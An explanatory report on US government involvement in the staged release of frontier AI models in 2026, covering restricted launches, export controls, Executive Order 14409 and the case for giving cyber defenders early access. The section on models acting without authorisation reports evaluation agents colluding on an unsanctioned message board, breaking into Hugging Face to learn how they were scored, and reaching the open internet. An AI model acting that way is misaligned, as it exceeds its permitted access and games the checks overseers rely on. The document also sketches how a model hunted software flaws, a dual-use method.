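# Government involvement in the staged release of frontier AI models

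## What staged release is, and how governments came to take part

Staged release is the practice of making an AI model available in steps, to more people or with more of its abilities at each step. The developer OpenAI made the practice widely known in 2019, when no government body had a say in it. In 2026 the US government began to take part. Officials tested models before launch, asked OpenAI to begin one launch with a small group of users, and ordered its competitor Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of two models days after their release. Each time, the issue was the release conditions, which are the terms on who may use a model, from when, and with which safeguards.

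A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

Much of what a developer can stage depends on where its safeguards run. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes one company's arrangement in some detail. OpenAI trains the model itself to refuse prohibited requests, and separate programs called classifiers check each answer as the model produces it. If a classifier detects a likely violation, the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation. If that review finds a violation, the user never sees the answer. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the whole account, because an attacker and an engineer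 repairing a software flaw may ask the same question about it. Apart from the trained refusals, these safeguards all run on systems the developer controls. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without any classifier or account check, and can often train the refusals away as well.

### Who, when, and with which abilities

A developer who stages a release can vary the group of users, the date, and the abilities and safeguards that come with access.

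Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a release limited to selected users. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

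GPT-5.6, a family of three OpenAI models, is an example of a release staged by date. Selected partners could use the models from 26 June 2026. General rollout was to follow on 9 July, just under two weeks later, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

A developer can also offer the same model with different safeguards to different users. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three access tiers in which the classifiers block less than they do for ordinary customers. A tester hired by a client to break into its network can then get help that Anthropic withholds from the general public.

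In practice these choices are linked. When Anthropic launched two models in the second week of June 2026, it opened Fable 5 to all users and kept Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Developers also hope to learn from the early steps. OpenAI wanted to find out from its preview whether the safeguards prevented misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work. A small group of vetted partners can readily report needless refusals, but it is a much weaker test of misuse because few of its members have any reason to attempt it. OpenAI planned for outside testers to keep attacking the safeguards during the preview.

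### Delay, withholding, recall and open weights

The partners used GPT-5.6 throughout the wait for its new launch date, so news reports that described the launch as postponed were only partly right. In a plain delay, nobody outside the company uses the model until the new date.

Permanent withholding is harder to distinguish from staged release, because the first stage may turn out to be the last. Anthropic wrote in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available beyond its partners. It hoped to release other models with similar abilities once it had better safeguards, which it planned to test first on a less risky model.

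A recall withdraws access that users already have. Anthropic used the word in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), after an export-control directive of 12 June led it to switch off both new models for every customer. It could do this within hours because customers use the models through servers and do not hold copies.

A developer cannot cut off access to a model once its weights are openly available. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, and the US government's testing centre then assessed it, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* notes. Such an assessment can warn users and inform policy, but it cannot limit who has the model or restore a safeguard that they have removed. The developer can still hold back a larger version, which is how staged release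 began.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in a large body of internet text, and it could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible English. OpenAI at first withheld the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", as quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). It released smaller versions first, with 124 million parameters (a measure of model size) in February 2019, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, followed on 5 November.

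OpenAI collected evidence between releases. By August it had given four research organisations the 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased full model to study, and it said that their findings, or malicious use of the version already released, could change its plan. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's texts out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, in order of size, and OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. But a group at the Middlebury Institute found that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for any of four extremist positions. OpenAI released the full model anyway, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

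That last finding deserves less weight than it would for a model on a company's own servers. People ran GPT-2 on their own machines, so OpenAI had no record of their requests, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. OpenAI also soon lost control of the pace. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Larger models from others appeared during the autumn, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, partly to give the field a complete test case. The staged release delayed the full model by about nine months.

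OpenAI made every decision in this episode itself. The company testified in Congress that year about synthetic media, but no official helped choose the release dates, the model sizes or the research partners.

### From voluntary commitments to requests

The US government took its first step in July 2023, when the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies promised to have their models tested before release, partly by outside experts.

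Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the federal government about the training, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The number of operations is a practical threshold because a company knows it before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The order gave officials no power to hold up a release.

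The federal government tested models through a new body within the Commerce Department, the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their public release. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This ended the reporting duty, but the two agreements survived because the companies had entered them voluntarily. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and MeriTalk noted that the new name dropped the word "safety". Testing continued, and by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their deployment, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security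 Tests*.

Concerns about cyber security changed the administration's course. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* traces the turn to Mythos Preview and to the OpenAI model that soon matched it. In early May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own testing agreements, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports. Trump was due to sign an executive order later that month but called off the signing, reportedly after technology executives objected. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes as narrower than the earlier text. Under the order, developers may choose to show certain models to the government before release.

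Officials went further than the order within the same month. On 12 June they issued an export-control directive against Anthropic. By 25 June the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to government-approved partners, a request that covered both who could use the model and when. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it the first such request before a launch. Officials also negotiated over safeguards, though less visibly. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic accepted a set of security commitments.

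The arrangements of the following months were again voluntary and partly out of public view. In August the White House met with a few large companies to review its framework for examining new models, which it had no plans to publish, Forlini (2026) reported. In September six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026). On the same day Trump ordered that the term "artificial intelligence" be replaced with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

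Meanwhile, the White House was becoming more directly involved in the work. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). A plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House followed, according to Reuters, citing the news site The Information (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). By November, former officials were saying that the centre reported informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

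### The US bodies involved

No single agency is in charge of model releases. The table is based on the text of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), and on the agencies' general responsibilities. In the order, a "covered frontier model" is one whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.

| Body | Role in the release of frontier models |
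|---|---|
| Department of Commerce | Oversees CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls and licences |
| CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026) | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations; part of the standards institute NIST |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House; made the GPT-5.6 request together with the science office |
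| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Advises the president on science and technology; its director has a consulting role under the order |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intelligence agency whose director decides which models count as covered frontier models |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Protects civilian federal networks and helps to design the voluntary framework |
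| Department of the Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws; helps to design the framework |

### Main events, April to November 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners only | Anthropic |
| 5 May | Commerce announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Axios |
| May | Trump calls off the signing of an AI executive order | SiliconANGLE |
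| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| 5 June | Trump signs a memorandum on AI for national security, NSPM-11 | Congressional Research Service |
| Second week of June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Tech Outlook |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both models after an export-control directive | Anthropic |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases the open-weight model GLM-5.2 | NIST |
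| 25 June | Press reports reveal the White House request to limit GPT-5.6 | Axios |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners | OpenAI |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the export controls on Anthropic's models | The Next Web |
| 9 July | Planned date for the general rollout of GPT-5.6 | Holmberg |
| 4 August | White House reviews its unpublished framework with companies | Forlini |
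| 29 September | Trump orders the change of term to "super intelligence" | The White House |
| 29 September | Six AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord with Trump | Mascellino |
| 4 October | Press reports Trump's announcement of the Super Intelligence Force | Carter |
| 6 October | Anthropic introduces three access tiers for security professionals | Anthropic |
| 12 October | Press reports a plan to move three CAISSI officials to the White House | Reuters |
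| 8 November | Press reports that CAISSI officials answer informally to a White House office | ABC News |

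## The safety argument for giving defenders a model first

The US government changed course in the spring of 2026 because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had already decided to hold back. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to attack software. Its skill at this came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made it better at repairing software. Anthropic could not easily offer one ability without the other, so it controlled who used the model first. It was already discussing the model with US officials when it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, but it made the decision to restrict access itself.

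Glasswing partners use the model to look for flaws in their own products and in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group brought in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

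On launch day, the company's security researchers explained the reasoning in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare them to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes, which also raised fears of helping attackers at first but are now a standard defensive tool. In the short run, though, attackers could gain more if developers release these models carelessly. Early access should let defenders secure the most important systems before similar models become widely available.

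This reasoning depends on five premises:

1. The model makes attacks much cheaper.
2. Defenders with early access can find and fix flaws in time.
3. The small group keeps the model contained.
4. No comparable model appears elsewhere during the interval.
5. The harm avoided exceeds the cost of delay.

If any of the first four fails badly, the head start achieves little, and even a slightly harmful delay is hard to justify.

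### How much cheaper attacks become

An attacker needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw that affects security, and an exploit, which is a working way to use that flaw. To test the search for vulnerabilities, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave Mythos Preview a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where flaws might lie and ran the program to check. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then reviewed each report and filtered out the trivial ones.

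One of these searches found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps in the data it has sent and updates it as the receiving computer confirms what has arrived. The code checked that the end of each confirmed range was plausible but didn't check the start. An attacker could make the 32-bit arithmetic overflow by sending a start value about 2³¹ away from any real one. OpenBSD then treated that value as both before the gap and after all the data confirmed so far. It deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

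The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The full thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

The larger advance was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, but in several hundred attempts it turned them into working exploits only twice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to run commands on someone else's computer, and had a complete exploit by morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this ability as one of the main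 reasons for the restricted release.

The model did not always succeed. It found a flaw in a program that keeps a cloud service's customers separate from one another, but could not build a working exploit for it.

Outsiders disagreed about how exceptional the model was. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models, found it was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. But more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the US government in June that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quotes their letter. Many of the signatories regularly used other models for security work, including open-source ones. Their objection matters because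 withholding a model can deny attackers only the capabilities it has beyond those of the best model they can already get.

So far, criminals and spies seem to make modest use of AI. The security company Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In the documented cases, people still chose the targets. The low figure could mean that easily produced exploits matter less than Anthropic feared, or that most attackers could not yet use the strongest models. The rating agency Moody's at least partly favours the second explanation, citing high computing costs and restricted access as the present limits on large AI-driven campaigns (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

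### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders with early access found flaws quickly. By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

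Repairs were much slower when the people who found the flaws did not control the code. By the same date, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some of the reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic expected many more fixes within the 90 days that customarily pass before a flaw is made public. But some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

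The gap had still not closed by 2 November, when Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) showed the following totals for open-source software. The totals cover flaws of every severity and include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
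| Flaws Anthropic reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Reports maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws maintainers fixed in a released patch | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck counted fewer fixes. Anthropic also keeps a ledger of each flaw it has reported or plans to report, and VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity found only 217 marked as fixed. Maintainers had received another 4,866 that were not marked as fixed, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the number of fixes had grown by just 15 since September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates.

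Both counts of fixes come from Anthropic's own records. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Anthropic's count of 629 includes every fix maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report, while VulnCheck's count of 217 includes only ledger entries marked "fixed". It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to sharpen its criticism. VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, most of which nobody has checked. It is fairer to compare fixes with the number of flaws reported to maintainers. Maintainers have fixed about 12% of those by Anthropic's count and 4% by VulnCheck's, and either figure is low after seven months.

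Neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own software, so the public record probably understates the benefit of early access. Some evidence suggests that companies fix vulnerabilities faster in their own code. Businesses used an Anthropic security product to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. They were fast because they controlled the code, and they did not need a withheld model, since the product ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale.

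Poor reports use up some of the maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 25 of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and the other six were of low severity. Outside firms confirmed 94% of reviewed candidates as real, but that share is hard to compare with Stenberg's experience because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. If other defenders can find the same flaws independently, attackers presumably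 can too.

Defenders do not have to fix every published flaw, because attackers exploit only a small share of them. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4% and finds it stable. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the share was about 1% in July for flaws that AI discovered. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws whose discovery it traced to Anthropic.

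These percentages are low, but the number of flaws catalogued in a year more than doubled, from about 48,000 in 2025 to about 100,000 by mid-November 2026. If attackers still exploited 1.4% of them, the number exploited would also double, from roughly 700 to 1,400. The percentages also exclude unpublished flaws, including the thousands that Anthropic is still checking or waiting to disclose.

A patch protects only those who install it. In data from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and 107 days to fix others. Attackers move faster. In Rapid7's sample of 43 newly exploited serious flaws, exploitation began an average of three days after public disclosure.

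Publishing a software flaw can prompt attackers to exploit it before users have patched it. In November VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records system, and set up vulnerable copies of the software as bait. According to *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026), attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days. A programme that finds more flaws than users can patch may therefore expose users who patch slowly for a time, while protecting those who patch quickly.

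### Keeping the model within the group

A handful of outsiders in a private group on the chat service Discord began using Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report recounted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using details about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company. Its members used the model continuously for about two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its report, but they had not used it for cyberattacks.

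Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The outsiders used the model on a server, and nothing in the reports suggests that they copied its weights. But they got in through a contractor's environment and by guesswork, and a state intelligence service has far better means of breaking in.

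David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also concluded that China must already have the model, but the only evidence he offered was how easy the first breach had been.

Restricting access to a model makes it harder to fix flaws in time. A group of 50 organisations is easier to supervise than one of 200, but it can repair less software. Anthropic requires new partners to meet security standards before they gain access. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. No one can vet and watch that many users as closely as the first 50. As the group grows, preventing misuse has to rely more on safeguards on the model and monitoring of accounts.

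### Comparable models during the interval

Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI already had one. Axios described its GPT-5.5 in early May as matching Mythos Preview, which gave Anthropic's partners a lead of about a month over GPT-5.5's users. GPT-5.5 does not necessarily end the head start, because it runs on OpenAI's servers and OpenAI can also apply safeguards and close accounts. An open-weight model of equal ability would end it, because its developer could not enforce either measure.

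Britain's AISI found that one open-weight model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow cyber tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on longer simulated attacks. AISI concluded that the model trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

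If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would reach its level between August and November 2026. But the lag may be different this time, because Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded at writing exploits by itself, so a model that equalled it in June still lacked the ability that had worried Anthropic. Open-weight developers might take longer than usual to add that ability, or less time if the methods have become common knowledge.

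In July, little more than three months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. It matched or exceeded Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A single benchmark result does not establish that Kimi K3 could write exploits as well as those models. In June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* had reported that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cyber security, according to two security evaluations. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's estimate. The tasks tested may explain the difference, since models that find flaws equally well can differ greatly in their ability to exploit them.

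A developer planning a head start for defenders in late 2026 could therefore count on a few months at most, or only a few weeks if the relevant rival is another American company.

### An illustrative 30-day head start

The following example is hypothetical, but it uses the reported times for repair and for rivals to catch up.

Suppose that defenders get a model on day 0 and everyone else gets it H days later. A rival releases an equally capable model, without effective safeguards, on day R. Attackers then have the ability from day A, the earlier of the two:

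A = min(H, R)

Suppose also that it takes F days from finding a flaw to running the repaired software. A flaw that defenders find on day d is closed in time if d + F ≤ A, so the last useful day for finding it is A − F. If A − F is negative, the head start comes too late for that system.

| Case | H | R | F | Last useful day for finding a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company repairs its own servers | 30 | 120 | 14 | Day 16 |
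| Customers must install the patch | 30 | 120 | 101 | None |
| A company repairs its own servers, but a rival follows quickly | 30 | 10 | 14 | None |
| Customers must install the patch, with a longer head start | 150 | 120 | 101 | Day 19 |

Anthropic said in May that patching a serious flaw takes 14 days on average. Adding Moody's median of 87 days for installation gives a total of 101 days. A company that finds flaws at an even pace can patch about half of them before the head start ends. Customers who take the median time to install patches get no protection from the same head start, although quicker ones do. A customer who installs every patch within two weeks is safe from flaws that defenders find in the first two days.

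In the last case, the 30 days of delay after the rival's release achieve nothing. A longer head start helps only until attackers can get the ability elsewhere. Faster repair helps in every case, which may be why Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches.

The example assumes that attackers can use the model freely once it is on general release. If its safeguards hold, attackers have to wait for the rival, and A equals R however long the head start is. The developer can therefore also use the interval to build safeguards. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a model of this class and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. The following week it released Fable 5, a limited version of the stronger Mythos 5, to the public. This was about nine weeks after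 the first partners' access became public knowledge.

### The cost of delay

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, objected to the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. He wrote that Trump had said a year earlier that the way to win the AI race was to favour innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". After Kimi K3 launched, he said, "This is how you lose the AI race." He argued that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down.

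Business leaders also worried about the restrictions. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, argued that American developers had advanced so quickly because they kept overtaking one another. One venture capitalist called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors, who might value AI companies less if the government could delay their best products.

Security officials were concerned that the government's own systems were vulnerable. An official told the Associated Press in June that one of Anthropic's Mythos models had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. Senator Mark Warner had said in a hearing, citing the head of the National Security Agency, that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The agency declined to comment. If Warner's account is accurate, releasing such a model before the government had repaired its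 networks could have helped China more than a delay of a few weeks would have. Sacks's point about repeated delays would still apply, because a government that finds new flaws with every model could justify a new restriction each time.

The harm from a delay depends on what it holds up. A developer that waits two weeks to sell a model can continue training the next one, so its technical lead over Chinese companies need not shrink by two weeks. But it loses revenue and user feedback, and customers may turn to a rival that is already available. Restrictions of several months would be more serious, particularly if Chinese developers are only four to seven months behind.

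Kimi K3 can be used to argue for or against giving defenders a model first. If China is about to have the same ability, withholding an American model protects little and deprives most defenders of a useful tool. The 100 security experts made a similar complaint about the June restrictions. But China's progress also makes it more urgent to repair important systems before such models spread. Both points favour giving many defenders a short head start over giving a few a long one.

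Nobody has calculated the benefit of giving defenders a head start in a way that would settle the dispute. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year, but says the figure is hard to establish. Even a correct total would not show how much of the damage a head start prevents.

### Models that act without authorisation

The argument so far concerns people who use a model to attack. In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating the cyber abilities of its agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.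 The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. METR found less evidence that they were trying to steal the answers.

Anthropic has also had smaller incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cyber evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, describes the fourth as another case of a model entering someone else's systems without authorisation.

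Early access for defenders does not address this problem. A staged release determines who may use a model, but no user had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents were already running inside OpenAI, so a later public launch would not have prevented the break-in. A release to partners could increase the danger, since each partner runs the model on its own network and may give it access to sensitive systems.

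Giving defenders a head start offers some indirect protection against AI agents, because better-patched systems are harder for anyone to enter. But patches can't stop an agent from misusing a password or permission that works as intended. Developers also need stronger isolation during tests, narrower permissions and monitoring that can stop an agent while it is working. They need these from the first internal test, well before anyone discusses release conditions.

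### Withholding a discovery

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In this case the danger came from knowledge of the weaknesses, and the companies informed the US government first. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

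Some defenders received a warning before the public did. On 2 December, the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), Britain's cyber security agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance.

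The companies withheld these findings independently of any timetable for releasing a model. A finding is in some ways easier to protect than a model, because a few people can keep it to themselves and no customer needs access to it. But a mathematical weakness is harder to repair than an ordinary software flaw. A maintainer can correct faulty code, whereas a weakness in the mathematics forces every user to replace the algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to complete their own switch until the first half of 2027.

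Keeping a weakness secret also works only until someone else discovers it, and two companies have already found such weaknesses independently. Their unreleased models may be able to find them again for any user who asks. Before the companies release those models, either they will need safeguards that block this work or enough of the internet will need to move to the newer standards.

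## Executive Order 14409: which models are covered and what developers are asked to do

Anthropic and OpenAI decided on their own whom to warn about the weaknesses in cryptography. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump had already offered developers a way to make such decisions with the government when a model is very good at hacking. Most of the order is about defending government networks and other important systems, partly through a clearinghouse for software flaws that was later called Gold Eagle. Only section 3 deals with the release of frontier models.

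### What section 3 contains

Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work and consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the standards institute NIST.

The benchmark, a set of scored tasks, measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a covered frontier model, but the order gives no sample tasks and no figure for the threshold. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

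The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials, but the order is unclear about what the director determines. In the Federal Register text, "Such a determination" directly follows the passage on setting the threshold. On a strict reading, the director sets the threshold, and the order doesn't specify who decides whether a given model reaches it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the director both powers, which is probably what the drafters meant.

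Through the framework, a developer can then do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
3. choose, together with the government, the trusted partners who will have early access.

Government access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but the order leaves the details to the framework. A developer deciding whether to take part would want to know those details, since a leak of the model's weights would be irreversible.

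Section 3 ends with a clause ruling out a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The White House had also denied in a social media post that it was conducting oversight of models, saying such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (King & Spalding, 2026). But the clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 leaves their other legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used its export control powers against Anthropic. Section 5 also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court.

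### When the 30 days end

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, who may be using it well before the public. The word "other" implies that the government counts as the first trusted partner. Many reports, including Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), described the 30 days as running up to public release. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, points out the difference.

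The order allows the government at most 30 days with a model before the partners get it. It sets no limit on how long the partners can then have the model before the public does, so the public may wait more than 30 days from the start of government access. A common misreading is that the 30-day limit covers the whole wait.

For GPT-5.6, counting back 30 days from the partners' access on 26 June gives 27 May, while the misreading, which counts back from the planned general rollout on 9 July, gives 9 June. The misreading gives no date for Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic did not plan a general release.

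Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer one week and still meet the order's terms. The order also assumes that every covered model will go to partners first, so it provides no date to count from if a developer plans to launch straight to the public.

### How the draft changed

Trump had meant to sign an earlier version on 21 May. He withdrew it when technology leaders were already at the White House, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order*. In *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, LaCasse cites a Politico report that Trump changed his mind after speaking with David Sacks, who had left his post as the administration's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired a presidential advisory council.

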